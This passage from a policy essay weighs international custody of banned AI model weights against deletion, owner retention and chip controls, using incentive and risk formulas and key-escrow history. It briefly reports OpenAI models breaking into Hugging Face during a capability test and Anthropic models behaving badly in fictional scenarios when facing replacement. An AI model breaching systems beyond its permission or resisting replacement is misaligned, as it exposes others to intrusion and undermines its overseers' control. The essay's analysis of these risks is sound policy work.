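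Automatic deletion would deter a host from seizing the store, because the host would know the weights would become unreadable whatever the other governments decided. For example, the enclosure could erase its outer key if it lost contact with the custodian for a week. But the same mechanism would let a rival delete a deposit by cutting a cable or bombing a power station. An event like the June 2025 strikes would trigger deletion even if the host had done nothing wrong.

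Linking deletion to withdrawal has a similar flaw, because a government with a hidden copy could leave the treaty, trigger the erasure of every deposit, and become the only one with a working model. The parties could limit automatic deletion to the store that has lost contact and require a vote of the shareholders before erasing its duplicate. A host that broke the seals would then get an unreadable copy, and the other parties would still have the duplicate.

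## Whether custody only moves the trust problem

When an owner reports that it has deleted a banned model, other governments have to trust that it kept no copy. They have to trust the owner under custody too, because it can hand over one copy and hide another. They must also trust a custodian, a host state and the people who hold the key shares. Custody can still be safer than deletion, but only if it makes owners less likely to hide copies and the store is hard enough to steal from.

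### Four ways to handle a banned model

States have two options besides deletion and custody. They could leave the weights with the owner, who would regularly prove that it still has them. Or they could leave the weights where they are and control the chips that could run them.

| Arrangement | Whom others must trust | To do what | For how long | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
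| Deletion | The owner and its staff | Keep no copy | As long as a copy would be useful | Someone uses a hidden copy, and the erased drives give no sign of it |
| International custody | The owner and its staff | Keep no second copy | As long as a copy would be useful | The same as for deletion |
| | The custodian, host state and key shareholders | Keep the deposit sealed and the shares secret | As long as the deposit exists | Broken seals, or a secret theft of the ciphertext and enough shares |
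| Storage by the owner with proofs of retention | The owner | Leave the weights unused and protect them from thieves | As long as the ban lasts | The owner runs the model and still passes every check |
| Control of the chips | Chip makers, chip owners and inspectors | Account for the chips and stop them from running the model | As long as anyone may have the weights | Someone runs the model on smuggled or unmonitored chips |

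Leaving the weights with their owner suits people who want a model preserved, and it creates no new store for thieves to attack. But a proof of retrievability would not show whether the owner was running the model, so a ban on running it would also need chip controls.

Chip controls work better against training than against running a finished model. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. To contain a dangerous model that already exists, states would therefore have to monitor even small clusters, and either recognise forbidden work on those chips or confirm that they run only approved models. Baker and colleagues think their methods for checking training could extend to large-scale use of models. They add that testing a company's public products wouldn't reveal secret uses such as cyber attacks.

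Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in one data centre and watching that centre closely. This would resemble custody of a model that is still running. It could preserve the model's everyday benefits, but the weights would be unencrypted while the chips were using them.

Existing chip controls have gaps. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had trained it on American chips smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. The controls still have some effect. In leaked remarks, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and could get only 16,000. A shortage that large can delay training, but 16 smuggled chips might be enough to run a stolen model.

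None of the four arrangements covers abilities that have already spread without the weights. In September 2026, US agencies said that six Chinese companies had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A distilled model has its own weights, so depositing or deleting the original would not affect it, and a treaty would have to ban it separately.

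### What custody adds to the risk, and how it divides trust

Critics of custody can point out that it keeps the main weakness of deletion and adds a store that has to be protected. An honest deletion leaves nothing to steal, but after an honest deposit the custodian has to protect the weights every day for decades, and a thief needs to succeed only once. Organisations that store AI models have been broken into before. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* describes how OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in 2026. A sealed store with no network connection would be much harder to enter, but its staff and the people holding shares of the key would still be targets.

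Supporters of custody can reply that no single party has to be trustworthy. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026), which is about keeping signed records secret, notes that a single custodian could inspect, alter, suppress or leak what it holds. If the decryption key were split among several custodians, a corrupt one could not read a deposit alone.

How much protection a divided cryptographic key gives depends on who can put pressure on the holders of its shares. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system for tracing the owners of AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf. The police ministry knows each person's identity, and a separate state agency knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither can identify an agent's owner alone, but a government that can compel both agencies can. He, Shan and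 colleagues, some of whom work for bodies involved in running the system, acknowledge this limit and say a divided key has the same weakness if all its holders are in one jurisdiction. A custodian should therefore spread the shares among rival governments that cannot give orders to one another.

Supporters can also argue that some failures of custody are visible. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes a standard set by Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Custody can meet this standard if a host breaks the seals before it has enough key shares, because the other holders are warned and can destroy theirs. It fails if someone secretly copies the ciphertext and steals the shares, or if the depositor has a hidden copy. Mittelsteadt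 adds that even imperfect methods can discourage cheating by leaving a violator unsure whether anyone will notice, but seals on the store would not make a depositor worry that a hidden copy might be found.

### Whether a depositor has less reason to hide a copy

The best argument for custody over deletion is that an owner who expects to get its model back has less reason to hide a copy. A simple calculation shows when this would work. Let *U* be the value to the owner of using the model secretly during the ban, *R* the value of having it afterwards, *p* the chance that the custodian returns it, and *c* the owner's loss if caught multiplied by the chance of being caught.

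An honest owner ends up with nothing under deletion, so hiding a copy is worthwhile if *U* + *R* is greater than *c*. Custody gives an honest owner an expected *pR*, so hiding a copy is then worthwhile only if *U* + (1 − *p*)*R* is greater than *c*.

Suppose that *R* is 10, *U* is 2 and *c* is 8. Under deletion the owner gains by cheating, because *U* + *R* = 12, which is more than *c*. If the owner has an even chance of getting the model back from a custodian, the total falls to 2 + 5 = 7 and it does better by being honest. But the owner cheats under custody too if either secret use is worth 6 instead of 2 (6 + 5 = 11) or the chance of return is 10 per cent instead of 50 (2 + 9 = 11).

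Custody would therefore mainly influence owners who want the model after the ban and believe they will get it back. These might include a company that can't sell access to a banned model, but they don't include a government that wants to use the model during the ban for cyber attacks or weapons research.

Both *p* and *R* may be small in practice. If a rival can block the return, the depositor may not expect to get its model back. An old model also loses value as it becomes cheaper to train an equally capable one, unless the treaty slows research. And a depositor who doubts the custodian will keep the model safe has a reason to keep a backup.

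A government might also hide a copy in self-defence because it suspects a rival of hiding one. The deposited copy would be a poor substitute for a hidden one if opening the store required the rival's consent, since a rival caught cheating could refuse. The treaty could waive the consent requirement when a party cheats, but the key rule would have to include that exception, and a government could then use a false accusation to get its model back.

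Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Daley gives the example of an agreement to declare large training runs. A country that expects a small lead to become lasting dominance would have little reason to join, whereas a country that is behind might welcome the warning that declarations provide. The same applies to custody, because returning a model decades later doesn't compensate a government for giving up an advantage it thinks it could make permanent now.

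No one has measured how often owners would hide copies under custody or deletion. Custody would plausibly lead to somewhat fewer hidden copies, particularly among companies, but it might have almost no effect on the governments that worry others most.

### When custody lowers the risk

Custody reduces the risk of unauthorised possession only if it lowers the risk from hidden copies by more than the store adds. Let *hD* be the chance that a hidden copy exists under deletion, *hC* the same chance under custody, and *b* the chance that someone gets usable weights out of the store without permission.

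Under custody, unauthorised possession can come about in two ways. With probability *hC*, there is a hidden copy. With probability 1 − *hC* there isn't one, and in that case the chance of a compromise still adds (1 − *hC*)*b*. Custody is therefore safer if:

*hD* > *hC* + (1 − *hC*)*b*

Suppose, for illustration, that *hD* is 0.30 and *hC* is 0.25. If *b* is 0.05, the total under custody is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2875, so custody is slightly safer than deletion. If *b* is 0.10, the total is 0.325, and deletion is safer.

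Rearranging the condition shows how secure the store has to be. Custody is safer if *b* is below (*hD* − *hC*) / (1 − *hC*). In the table, *hD* is always 0.30, and all figures are illustrative.

| Chance of a hidden copy under custody (*hC*) | Highest chance of compromise at which custody is no riskier |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 0.067 |
| 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 0.222 |

If custody has no effect on hidden copies, any risk to the store makes custody worse than deletion. The comparison therefore depends on whether the incentive argument holds, unless custody brings other benefits.

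The limit on *b* covers the whole life of the deposit, so a limit of 6.7 per cent over 30 years allows an average risk of only about 0.23 per cent a year. If a treaty kept deposits indefinitely, the cumulative risk would eventually exceed any limit unless the yearly risk kept falling.

Dividing the key can make *b* much smaller than the chance that somebody seizes the building. In the earlier examples, a store had a 5 per cent chance of seizure over ten years, and a host with one share of a 3-of-5 key had a 5.2 per cent chance of obtaining two more. If these chances are independent, the probability of both is about 0.26 per cent. But if the host can count on two allies to give it their shares, it only has to seize the building, and the probability is 5 per cent. Who holds the other shares could therefore matter more than how secure the building is.

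The formula measures only whether anyone has the model without permission, not how many do. If each compromise gives the weights to one more party, the expected number of unauthorised holders under custody is *hC* + *b*. With *b* at 0.05, this is 0.30, the same as under deletion, so custody's small advantage disappears.

Who ends up with the model also matters. A hidden copy leaves it with a state or company that already had it, whereas a robbery could give it to a terrorist group or a government that could not have trained it. States that fear a model spreading more than they fear its original owner continuing to use it should demand a lower *b* than the formula allows.

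### The cryptographers' objections to key escrow

Cryptographers have long argued against a similar idea called key escrow, in which a third party keeps keys that can decrypt other people's data. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which the government would have a master key. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) set out the technical risks and costs of such systems. The government abandoned its push for key escrow in 2000. After British and American leaders again called for access to encrypted data, many of the same cryptographers restated their objections in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015).

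The complexity objection to giving police access to all encrypted services mostly doesn't apply to a store of weights. That access would involve hundreds of thousands of software developers and thousands of police agencies, and each new feature could interact with others to create a security flaw. Police would also use the system in secret, which makes it harder to test. A custodian might protect a few dozen files for a small group of shareholders, who could test the equipment together before using it.

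The objection that escrow creates a valuable target does apply. Abelson and colleagues describe how unknown intruders used an interface built for lawful wiretaps to tap the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, in 2004 and 2005. More recently, Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon reached similar systems at American phone companies, and the FBI said the hackers had copied some information covered by court orders (Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025)). An official cited in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) said the wiretap systems were only one of several targets.

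Wiretap systems have to be available at short notice, which makes them harder to protect than a sealed store. Abelson and colleagues point out that rapid police access would make it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders, which are normal precautions for keys this valuable. A custodian can do both, because opening the store could take weeks without harming anyone. This advantage would disappear if a treaty promised depositors or researchers quick access.

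Dishonest or careless key holders remain a serious problem. In *Entries Tagged "key escrow"*, Schneier posted a 2018 statement warning that nobody can detect the theft of a key, that special hardware for protecting keys is vulnerable, and that insiders can be turned. The statement also said that the proposed system had no way to renew its keys. A custodian could renew its keys, but the other warnings would still apply. Abelson and colleagues mention the theft of personnel records from the US government, which could give thieves leverage over officials for many years. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to decide which key holders to blackmail.

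Modern messaging services limit the damage from a stolen key by using a new key for each exchange and then deleting it, a practice called forward secrecy. Escrow conflicts with this because somebody has to keep a key that still works later. Custody conflicts with it too, because a deposit that nobody could ever decrypt would amount to deletion.

Abelson and colleagues also ask who would hold the keys to data sent between the United States and China, and whether one government could get access without the other. They consider such questions a major obstacle for global communications. A treaty could settle them for a few dozen files by requiring both governments to consent to any access.

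It would be harder to prevent governments from extending the arrangement. Once a custodian existed, a government might require companies to deposit lawful models too, as a condition of doing business. He and colleagues make a similar distinction about the Chinese tracing system. In their view, dividing the information answers the objection about a single target and partly answers the one about complexity, but not the one about precedent.

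The escrow objections are strongest when the alternative to custody is deletion, because custody then preserves a secret that could have been destroyed. If the alternative is to leave the weights in an AI company's ordinary data centre, moving them to a sealed store with a divided key would probably make them safer.

### Benefits outside the risk calculation

A state might accept a somewhat higher risk of unauthorised possession in return for preserving the weights. The most obvious benefit is that the parties can reverse a ban. They may ban a model for exceeding a limit on training computation and later learn that it was harmless. The value of the stored weights then depends on how long it would take to train a replacement.

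The deposit could also be used to identify leaked copies, including with tests devised later, and to research defences. Such research matters because states that obey a ban can fall behind in understanding what it covers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that past treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while violators continued to learn.

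Some people also want to preserve models for the models' own sake. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep its released models and any future models it uses heavily in-house. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI developers.

Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some of its models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and the company hopes gentler treatment will make this less likely. "Most speculatively", it added, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not promise to act on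 them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

A treaty that required deletion could force Anthropic to break its promise to preserve model weights. Custody would preserve them and could protect them even if the company closed. It might not satisfy someone who thinks a model has an interest in running, because a sealed model might never run again. But it would keep running the model possible while researchers try to find out whether models have interests at all.

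On its own, the chance that a model has interests is a weak reason to keep one that could cause a catastrophe if someone stole it. It is a stronger reason to keep models that are banned because of how much computation was used to train them and that have shown no dangerous abilities. A treaty could provide for keeping those models and deleting the most dangerous ones.

### Sceptics of AI arms control

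Some critics would reject both custody and the ban it is meant to support. Dodge and Hochberg argue that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary, and that weights, chip time and engineering talent are all unsuited to inspection. They expect China to cheat while American courts make American companies obey. They also think China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind.

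Inspectors can hash and test weights that an owner has handed over, so the claim about inspection is too broad. It does hold for whether a declaration is complete.

The risk formula also doesn't show which country bears more of the risk when compliance is unequal. If an American owner has a 5 per cent chance of hiding a copy and a Chinese owner has a 45 per cent chance, the average is 25 per cent, as in the earlier example, but the United States bears most of the risk. An American government that believed these figures would reject custody however secure the store was. Dodge and Hochberg base their expectation on China's conduct under trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. That record is a reason for caution, but it can't establish how likely China is to hide a model. Chinese officials could also list reasons to distrust the United States.

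Dodge and Hochberg also draw a lesson from Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to respond to. Custody reduces this problem when a host seizes the store, because a few shareholders can make the deposit unreadable without persuading the rest of the world to impose sanctions. They cannot do the same to a hidden copy.

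They would prefer the United States and its allies to deny chips and chip-making equipment to China without seeking its agreement. They acknowledge that enforcement is poor, and their examples include fraud charges in Singapore over servers with restricted chips and a Reuters review that found 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Denying chips also does nothing to secure weights that already exist in either country. States could combine chip controls with custody, but China would be less likely to hand over its models if the system's other members were trying to keep it behind.

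### Who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable

Daley is more moderate than Dodge and Hochberg. He thinks limited monitoring of AI could be worthwhile if both sides want it, but that experts alone cannot decide when verification is good enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no measurement showed that three inspections were too few or seven were enough. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

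Opponents of a test ban could stress that a state could really hide a test by muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity, and argue that any chance of success rules out a ban. Supporters could stress how difficult this would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Opponents of custody could make the same argument about hidden copies, and could also dispute the security of the store. In the illustrative calculation, raising the chance that the store is compromised from 5 to 10 per cent reverses the result. Governments could easily disagree by that much, and each could choose the figure that supported the policy it already wanted.

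More intrusive inspections don't necessarily settle such disputes. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts, and critics use the doubts to demand more access. A search for hidden copies could easily follow this pattern, because inspectors would want to see a company's storage systems and logs, which also contain commercial secrets and perhaps government secrets. Daley recommends designing the equipment so that the inspected side can check exactly what information leaves the building.

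He also recommends joint tests before governments commit to fixed positions. He cites as a precedent a group of scientific experts who spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. He thinks work on AI would have to move much faster. For custody, the two sides could build a trial store, put a published model in it and pay skilled teams to break in. The results would help them agree on how likely a thief is to succeed. No similar trial could show how many governments would hide a copy of a model they really wanted.
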